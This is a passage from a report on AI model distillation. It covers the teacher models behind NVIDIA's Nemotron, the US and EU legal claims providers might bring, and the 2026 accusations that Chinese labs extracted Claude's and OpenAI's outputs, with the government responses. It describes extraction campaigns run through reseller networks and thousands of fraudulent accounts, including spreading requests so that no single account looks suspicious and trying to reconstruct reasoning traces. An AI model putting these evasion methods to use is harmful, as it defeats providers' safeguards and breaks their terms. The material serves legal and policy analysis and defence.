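Few developers publish enough to let others trace these chains. NVIDIA is an exception, because its description of Nemotron 3 Ultra names the teacher for most of its synthetic datasets. Interconnects describes the recent Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the list supports this:

| Teacher | What it contributed | Amount |
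|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with Mistral NeMo | Synthetic text based on web pages | 415.8 billion tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Translated web text | 389.9 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Mathematics training examples | 1.9 million examples |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K2 | Science reasoning without tools | 2.1 million examples |
| GLM-5 | Conversations | 1.3 million examples |

Mistral NeMo and gpt-oss are not Chinese, and gpt-oss-120b also appears throughout the coding data. The list also includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. This model helped to generate a mathematics dataset of 4.6 billion tokens. Its distillation from R1 causes little trouble, because DeepSeek had publicly invited people to distil R1.

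Other entries are harder to assess. For example, a Gemma 3 model helped produce a set of 44,091 safety examples. The older Gemma terms would apply to Nemotron only if NVIDIA had used those examples to make Nemotron perform like Gemma, which seems unlikely because the set is small and about safety.

NVIDIA's list also includes closed models. It names GPT-5.5 as the source of a mathematics dataset, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 for a private search dataset from a third party. Claude 4 Sonnet filtered 1.2 million examples of code for designing computer chips. NVIDIA may have had permission for all of this, but the list doesn't include the terms of access. Several other entries give the teacher as "undisclosed", so there may have been more closed teachers.

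Lambert, who worked on the OLMo models at Ai2, writes in Interconnects that they are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. He doesn't say there which closed models were used or how much data they supplied, but he is describing his own team's work, so his statement is good evidence that closed models played some part. A model can therefore be fully open source, with published training data, and still have been trained partly on a closed model's outputs.

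OpenMDW-1.1 gives anyone NVIDIA's permission to train on Nemotron's text, but it comes with no promise from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Someone who trains on that text is in a better position than someone who breaks a no-compete clause directly, because they have made no agreement with those three companies about it. A developer who wants a teacher model that was not trained on closed models' output, even indirectly, will struggle to find one with records good enough to prove it.

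### The political risk of Chinese teachers

Several of the strongest permissively licensed teachers are Chinese, and American companies use them widely. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of Chinese models to lower prices and to performance close to that of American models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on them. A developer who complies with a Chinese model's licence can still run into trouble with the US government or with customers who fear such trouble.

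The bans US agencies have imposed are fairly narrow. The Navy and the Pentagon have both banned the use of DeepSeek, the Pentagon after finding employees using the chatbot on work computers, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). A rule about what employees may use doesn't obviously cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's text. Designating a company a supply-chain risk would go much further, by forcing firms with government ties to separate from it.

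Officials have considered broader measures. In 2025, the Commerce Department looked at adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability. Kimi K3 revived these ideas in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", as Lawfare reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

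The administration had not settled the matter by August. Its framework for reviewing new models stated that it does not restrict open models after their release. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who described limits on Chinese models as a separate "access and procurement fight" still under negotiation.

Host liability would probably lead American hosts to withdraw Chinese models, which could stop a data-generation project partway through. An Entity List designation could cut off new releases, but it is less clear how it would affect weights already downloaded or text already generated with them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists two other proposals, a ban on Chinese models in government systems and disclosure requirements. Officials applying such a ban would have to decide whether it covers models trained on Chinese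 models' output. If it did, it could apply to Nemotron, an American model with many Chinese teacher models.

US companies that build on Chinese models also face a less formal risk, as Interconnects reports that congressional oversight has targeted them. Lambert doesn't expect any bill to ban open models outright. He worries more about vague rules and paperwork that small developers, unlike large companies, can't absorb.

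The company that plans to sell a general assistant has the most to lose, especially if it wants government customers. The company with the private message classifier could replace its teacher and grade the messages again. The university group can't recall a dataset that others have already downloaded, but it can label each example with the model that wrote it. Anyone who later has to avoid a particular teacher could remove that model's examples and retrain.

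## Whether the restrictions can be enforced

A provider doesn't need a court's permission to close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, but it needs a legal claim to recover money or stop the sale of a student model. As of early December 2026, there is no known court ruling on distillation from a language model, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about phone listings, insurance quotes and police databases.

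The best-known argument against the providers is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable under US law. AI companies probably hold no copyright in their models' output, so it is unclear what they are licensing. Contract claims may then fail because they would recreate a kind of copyright by private agreement, and other federal laws offer providers little help. Henderson and Lemley compare the provider to a dictionary publisher that tells readers how they may use the words they looked up. They expect clauses against competition to do worse in court than clauses against harmful uses.

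A dictionary's readers haven't promised the publisher anything, though, and a provider's customers have. That makes contract the provider's most natural claim.

### Breach of contract

The provider must prove that the customer accepted the terms and broke them, and, if it wants damages, that the breach caused a loss. Acceptance is usually easy to prove, because US courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. It gets harder when the requests came through a reseller or a string of accounts. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that the provider then has to prove who acted and under which account.

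Providers can prove that a customer accepted their terms more easily than they can prove that the customer broke them. A provider can see from its logs that a customer requested 50,000 worked mathematics problems in one night, but not what the customer did with them. A student model that identifies itself as Claude in its output may indicate a breach, but it could have learned the name from Claude's text on the web, which is common. In a lawsuit, the provider could demand the developer's training records, but it would first need enough evidence to start the case.

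The provider's loss may be the hardest part to prove. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $20,000 on a closed model's API, trains an assistant on the output and sells $3 million of access in a year. The provider can't simply claim the $3 million. If the developer could have sold $2.7 million using an open-weight teacher instead, the breach accounts for only $300,000 of the sales. If a fifth of that would otherwise have gone to the provider, its lost revenue is $60,000, and its lost profit is smaller. The contract's cap on damages could cut the award to $20,000.

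An injunction could be more useful to a provider than damages. Hulse, Newby and colleagues write in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that injunctions are unusual in contract cases but possible where money would not repair the harm. It is uncertain whether a court would ban the use of an existing student model. An order to stop using the API would add little, since the provider can cut off access itself.

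The closest contract dispute so far is between two legal research companies, Fastcase and Alexi. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Fastcase licensed its case-law database to Alexi for a stated purpose, and alleges that Alexi then used the data to train and run a competing AI product. Alexi denies any breach and argues that the agreement allows it to use AI models to write research memos. In December 2025, it asked the court to restore its access while the case continued. Even a win for Fastcase would be an imperfect guide to whether AI providers can enforce their restrictions, because Fastcase's licence set out what one customer could do with the data, while an AI provider relies on standard terms that many customers accept.

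### Whether copyright law displaces the clause

Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, some state-law claims. The Act expressly preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts can also reject a claim that would obstruct the Act's purposes, which include leaving some material free for everyone to use. The article *Contractual Override* (2025) points out that the Act makes a copyright owner's exclusive rights subject to limits such as fair use. A contract can include terms meant to remove those limits.

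The providers' best precedent is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on discs with a licence that banned commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that the listings had no copyright protection and enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, restricts only the people who agree to it. On this reasoning, OpenAI can enforce a customer's promise about its output without owning the output.

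Other courts have been less receptive. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms, because the claim was too similar to a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims over scraping public posts. He objected that X was trying to create its own version of copyright over posts that belonged to its users. Henderson and Lemley see these recent trends as bad for AI companies.

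A provider can make two arguments against preemption. First, a clause like OpenAI's bans only one use of the text, not copying it. Second, text with no human author may fall outside the Copyright Act's subject matter, in which case there would be no reason for the Act to override a contract about it. But courts have applied preemption to facts and other unprotected material, because otherwise state law could restrict what Congress left free to use. It isn't clear whether a court would do the same for machine-written text.

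Henderson and Lemley also point out that no model creator had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction under such terms. They suspect the companies have good reason to avoid testing the terms in court. That is plausible, but closing an account is also far cheaper than suing, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence about who would win one. They also argue about what the law should be, saying that these terms discourage honest research, limit competition and create "quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". A judge bound by *ProCD* could agree with all of that and still enforce the clause.

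Providers have a strong reason to keep relying on contracts. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that a lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from accumulated learning, and describes contracts as a workaround for deciding who gets that learning.

### Copyright in the output

To win a copyright claim, a provider must own a valid copyright and show that the developer copied protected expression. US copyright requires a human author. In 2023, the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a person. A federal court took the same view that year in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. The case concerned a picture whose owner had named his AI system as the author.

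A provider has a weak claim to be the author of its model's answers. It could argue that its staff wrote the principles, example answers and hidden instructions that influence everything the model writes, but they didn't choose the words of any particular answer. Henderson and Lemley conclude that if an output has a human author, that author is more likely to be the user. The Copyright Office often doesn't count writing a prompt as authorship either. The ownership clauses in providers' terms further weaken their claim.

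The provider could argue instead that the student model is an unauthorised copy of the teacher model, but this is also difficult. An automated process produces a model's weights, and courts may see them as functional, like a machine part. Hulse and colleagues add that the student may have a completely different architecture. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but it is of limited use if the output behind the lock isn't copyrighted.

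### Why *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* doesn't settle the question

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 as the first US appellate ruling on copyright and AI training. The case involved ROSS Intelligence, which had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, ROSS hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled on a scale from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers did by hand roughly what a teacher model does when it generates questions and grades answers.

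The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for Westlaw, the research service ROSS wanted to replace. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) upheld the lower court's ruling that the headnotes were copyrightable and that ROSS's use of 2,243 of them was not fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

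ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it used only during training. According to Brinsa, the court found this use at best "minimally transformative", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The court also noted that ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but had used the headnotes because they were easier.

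The same reasoning would probably not help a closed provider sue a competitor that trains on its model's answers. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it matters only if there is a copyright to infringe. Because people did not write the answers, as they did the headnotes, the provider's claim would probably fail on that point before the court considered fair use.

The court also stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the ruling almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) treats the ruling as a warning to AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright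 doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Under a broader view of merger, copyright wouldn't protect many short factual answers, even those written by a person.

The ruling could still affect synthetic data when a teacher model repeats somebody else's work. If it reproduces several pages of a chemistry textbook, those pages have a human author. The publisher could cite *ROSS* against a developer who used them to train a competing chemistry tutor.

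### The risk to the labs of claiming property

AI companies could ask courts or Congress to recognise property rights in model outputs, but this could hurt them in their disputes with authors. A lab would have to argue that something it owns passes from its model's weights through the output text into a student model. Authors who sue the labs claim that their protected expression passes from their books into the weights. If a court accepts that protected material survives training on model outputs, labs will find it harder to deny that it survives training on books.

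If a lab argues that distillation is not fair use because the student model competes with the teacher, authors can make a similar argument about AI text that competes with their books. A lab accused of scraping a website against its terms would want to argue that copyright law overrides those terms, but its own customers could then make the same argument against its no-compete clause.

Labs can avoid most questions about who owns the output by suing users for breach of contract or for misrepresenting their identity, since neither claim requires the lab to own the output.

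### Trade secrets and patents

To prove a trade-secret claim, the provider must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the provider took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the other side obtained it by improper means. Model weights and training methods can easily qualify, but a model's answers are much harder to describe as secret because the provider sells them to anyone with an account.

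*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) gives the provider some support for a trade secret claim. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes from it online. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that a database could still be a trade secret when each quote was public, and that taking so many with a bot could be improper. A provider could make the same argument against a competitor that collects millions of answers through a network of fake accounts.

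The comparison is imperfect because a competitor with enough quotes can rebuild most of an insurance database, but a model doesn't store its answers in a table, and even a million answers don't reveal its weights. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts that the labs have described. Federal trade-secret law also treats reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, as a proper way to discover a trade secret. A ban on reverse engineering in the provider's terms might support a contract claim without making the outputs secret.

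Sokhansanj considers a trade-secret claim stronger if a developer obtains full reasoning traces or token probabilities that the provider keeps private, but finds no evidence that this is happening. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's "chain-of-thought processes". The two accounts may be compatible, because a user can ask a model to explain its steps in the answer without obtaining the private trace. One recent lawsuit claimed that tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards was trade-secret theft, but Sokhansanj reports that the parties settled before the court considered the merits.

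Patents protect methods, so a provider wouldn't need to own the model's output. Hulse and colleagues suggest patenting a process that takes a new kind of teacher model, generates outputs from it and trains a student on them. The provider would have to disclose its invention to get the patent, and would still have to prove which teacher the developer used. A reliable watermark in the teacher's text could help prove this. Sokhansanj is less optimistic because distillation doesn't in itself copy a patented method. He also notes that the frontier labs haven't alleged patent infringement.

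### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. To sue under it, a provider normally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. These can include the cost of investigating an intrusion.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant hadn't exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The test was whether he was entitled to reach that part of the system, whatever his purpose. A developer who uses a valid API key to generate training data against the terms is in a similar position.

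Courts have, however, ruled against defendants who got around a block. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld convictions of defendants who used a public state website but entered other people's credentials to obtain protected records. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to what happens after a provider bans a developer. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop accessing its site and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that this access was unauthorised.

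A developer who generates 200,000 examples on an ordinary account has therefore probably broken a contract but not this law. The provider has a much stronger case if it bans the developer and the developer returns under a false name. The case is less clear if the developer opens ten accounts to avoid a rate limit before any ban. The provider could argue that the limit is a barrier and that the extra accounts evade it. The developer could reply that anyone may open an account and that nobody stole a password.

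Just Security considers that unauthorised-access charges fit campaigns that used fraudulent credentials more directly than trade-secret charges do, but doubts that US authorities could easily enforce indictments against people in China. Even a successful claim would be about access to the teacher model and wouldn't automatically give the provider control over a student model that already exists.

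Hulse and colleagues also consider trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property. A court applied this to automated requests to a website in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). The provider usually has to show that the requests harmed its system's performance or availability, which would be difficult if a developer paid for the requests and spread them over several months.

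### The competition-law objection

A developer could argue that the no-compete clause is illegal. The federal Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and California has a law against contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a restraint between businesses isn't automatically void and that courts must weigh its benefits and harms to competition.

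The developer argues that a few companies own the best teacher models and stop customers from using them to build alternatives. The providers would answer that they spend heavily on their models and need to stop competitors from benefiting for free. OpenAI could add that its clause still lets customers build a competing model without OpenAI's output. Anthropic's clause is broader, so it is harder to defend this way.

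If a developer could have done nearly as well by training on text from a good open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, the provider will struggle to prove large damages, and the developer will struggle to prove that the clause keeps competitors out of the market. Showing that several providers have similar clauses isn't enough to prove collusion, because companies can copy each other's terms without agreeing to act together.

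Legislators could void problematic terms or penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones, and Newman and Sawicki (2026) discuss both options in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. At present, a company that writes an invalid clause risks little, and cautious customers may obey it anyway.

### Contracts over unprotected data in the European Union

EU law treats contracts over unprotected data differently. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison company had taken flight data from Ryanair's website, whose terms banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. EU law gives lawful users of protected databases some rights that a contract can't remove. The EU's Court of Justice held that these rules don't apply to a database with neither copyright protection nor the EU's special database right. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of its data by contract,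 subject to national law.

Closed models' outputs may well be unprotected in the same way. EU copyright requires a creation that reflects its author's own choices, and the database right protects investment in collecting existing material, not in creating it. In the United States, Henderson and Lemley start from the lack of copyright to challenge the terms. In the EU, under *Ryanair*, the lack of protection can give the provider more freedom to set terms, though national contract law and competition law could still limit a no-compete clause.

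### A researcher who never signed the terms

Suppose the university group uses a closed model to write 100,000 mathematics problems and solutions, and publishes them. A researcher at another institution, who has never had an account with the provider, downloads the dataset and trains a competing model on it.

- **Contract.** The no-compete clause doesn't bind the researcher, though the provider can pursue the university group if it broke the terms. The dataset may also have its own licence, but the group may own little in the text that it could license.
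- **Copyright.** The machine-written solutions probably have no copyright owner. Problems that members of the group wrote themselves might have one, as might any textbook passages that the teacher repeated.
- **Trade secrets.** Someone who knowingly uses a stolen secret can be liable without having stolen it. But the provider would first have to show that the answers were secret, and they are now on a public website.
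- **Computer misuse.** The researcher accessed the site that hosts the dataset, not the provider's computers.

The provider's best remaining claim is probably tortious interference, which means deliberately causing someone to break a contract. Thomson Reuters also brought this claim against ROSS, but the Third Circuit's ruling covered only the copyright questions. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS had obtained the headnotes through its contractor, LegalEase, after failing to get a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. On appeal, ROSS didn't dispute that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying.

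Downloading a finished dataset is very different from that, because the researcher did nothing to make the university group break its contract. It would be different if the researcher had asked the group to generate the data, paid for it, or supplied the list of prompts. Hiring a contractor to use the closed model is therefore a poor way to avoid the terms.

A researcher may also have agreed to the terms without remembering it. Many people have a ChatGPT account, and a university may have an agreement that covers its staff. OpenAI could then argue that its ban on using "Output" to develop competing models applies to a dataset someone else generated. The researcher could answer that "Output" means text the service returned to the customer who agreed to the terms, not to another customer. Anthropic would find it harder to argue that its ban covers the dataset, because its clause restricts access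 to its service.

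## Large-scale unauthorised distillation and the government response

The closed providers spent much of 2026 publicly accusing Chinese companies of distilling their models and asking the US government to act, rather than testing their legal claims in court. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that the providers preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

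### The accusations

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges |
| 22 July | White House | Moonshot AI | No figure |
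| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA | Six companies | Billions of tokens |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million exchanges |

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the first three companies together made over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it accused them of breaking its regional rules as well as its terms of service. They allegedly bought access from resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and hid who was making them.

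The companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot wanted those skills too, along with data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. It also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

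Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence can show who sent the requests, but it is weaker evidence of what they did with the answers. The MiniMax case is the most convincing on that point, because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

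OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February letter to a House committee, describing "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other US laboratories (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers in June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the accusation covered activity through more than 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged roughly 26 exchanges per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so a provider that looked at each account separately might see nothing wrong.

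In July, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US government began to name companies itself, as *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of US models on many Chinese ones. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection. The watermarks would be good evidence if Bessent meant signals that providers had hidden in their models' text, but much weaker evidence if he meant only that some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

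The most detailed government accusation is a joint advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They say the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and that the Chinese government "likely" knew about them.

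The advisory names the models allegedly used to train particular Chinese models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's output and Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's. CyberScoop also reports that the agencies linked DeepSeek's R1 and a later model to twelve US models, including Grok 4. The Grok 4 claim can't apply to the original R1, because xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1.

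Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, Anthropic's strongest. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic that month linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. The 23 million may include some exchanges from February's accusation, so adding the figures could count some twice.

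No outsider has verified these counts. SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a firm response, describes the February and June figures as provider allegations in its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report also treats them as lower bounds, since Anthropic can count only what it detects.

### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little, which leaves governments to make most of the public argument. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (2026) asked them about the advisory, though their silence isn't an admission.

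China's embassy called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on 9 September, describing distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accusing the United States of double standards. The ministry said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

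The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models, as NVIDIA's list of teacher models for Nemotron shows, but those models' licences allow it. The US complaint is about companies that used a closed service after its owner had refused them access, which the ministry's statement does not address.

Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. It made no concrete commitments.

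### What Washington has done

The White House set out its policy on 23 April in a memorandum called NSTM-4, which Kratsios sent to the heads of federal agencies. It accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported, but named no companies. The memorandum committed the government to four things:

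- sharing information with US AI companies about the campaigns
- helping those companies to coordinate their defences
- developing best practices for detecting and stopping distillation
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

Only the last promise could directly hurt a Chinese company, and it commits the government only to considering measures. Uren calls this "borderline funny". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* is more positive and argues that the memorandum is a step towards penalties. The article also identifies an obstacle to the second promise. AI companies compete with each other, and their lawyers worry that exchanging information about suspicious accounts could break antitrust law. The article argues that narrow exchanges would probably be legal, but recommends that the government confirm this.

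A presidential memorandum followed on 5 June and, according to Caixin Global, required agencies to partner with companies to protect advanced AI from distillation. The September advisory also focused on defence, recommending better detection, changes to how models respond to suspected distillers, and more information sharing between companies.

#### Bills in Congress

The main bill is H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. Its text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), describes its target as the extraction of "key technical features" from closed American models. The bill would work in stages:

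1. Within 180 days, the government would identify the foreign companies responsible and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts.
2. It would publish a list of them, report to Congress and update its findings for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
4. The president could also block their property and transactions, but would not have to.

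An article in Just Security defends the president's discretion as a source of leverage, because the government can offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops unauthorised distillation. The same discretion would also let a president do nothing. The first stage might be more useful than the sanctions, since it would require the government to assess how much each laboratory depends on distillation.

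The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated in May that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. Accounts differ on whether the full House has since passed it, but the official records from April and May show only the committee's approval.

A separate bill from October concerns guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* had recommended that NIST develop a framework covering access controls, detection and response. It argued that smaller model providers and resellers would benefit most because they lack the large laboratories' expertise.

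#### Sanctions and export controls

By mid-October, the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Bessent's threat of sanctions came a month later.

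Adding a company to the Entity List does not necessarily stop it from releasing competitive models. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military, and the company has continued to release such models.

IAPS suggests another route, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. If the president finds that a foreign company knowingly took part in serious theft of trade secrets, the act requires him to impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on it. The government first used the act in February 2026. Applying it to distillation would mean treating a model's capabilities, extracted through millions of answers, as a trade secret. IAPS acknowledges that this would be a new interpretation, and a provider suing under trade-secret law would face the same difficulty.

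The measure that has hurt Chinese laboratories most directly restricts their access to computing power, whether or not they have distilled anything. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

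None of these measures targets an American university or start-up, but the providers' own defences could affect one. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent users often posed as them. It also looks for large numbers of similar requests about one narrow skill. The university group's plan to generate 100,000 mathematics problems would fit that description, so the group should tell the provider about the project before starting it.

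Just Security warns that if the president blocked a Chinese laboratory's property, this could affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for US firms whose products use that laboratory's open-weight models.

### How many tokens 16 million exchanges contain

The 16 million exchanges contain far less text than a modern training run uses. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens before teaching it to act as an assistant. Anthropic has not published the length of Claude's answers in the February cases, so the table below gives rough estimates of the total text, based on three assumed average lengths.

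| Assumed tokens per answer | Total in 16 million answers | As a share of 15.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1% |

Even on the highest assumption, the answers come to about 1 per cent of one model's initial training data, and three companies shared them. They could still have mattered, because developers use most text of this kind later in training, when datasets are much smaller. The middle estimate is about three times the size of OpenThoughts 3, the large public reasoning dataset described earlier.

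Some short exchanges also have a large effect on training. A grade may take only a few tokens, but it can determine which of the student's own answers the training rewards. Anthropic reports that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its scores. A 300-token task could lead the student to write, and learn from, hundreds of thousands of tokens of its own. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have mattered even though they made up less than 1 per cent of the February total.

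Other exchanges are worth less than their number suggests. A coding agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one job. If MiniMax's jobs took 50 exchanges each, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 completed jobs. Resellers also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and a careful developer would discard answers that failed its checks.

A small, well-chosen dataset can also be useful. The Reuters investigation describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used GPT-4o mini to translate the answers and produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

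### How much of China's progress distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Bessent went further on the day of the advisory, telling an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but US officials who want support for export controls have an interest too.

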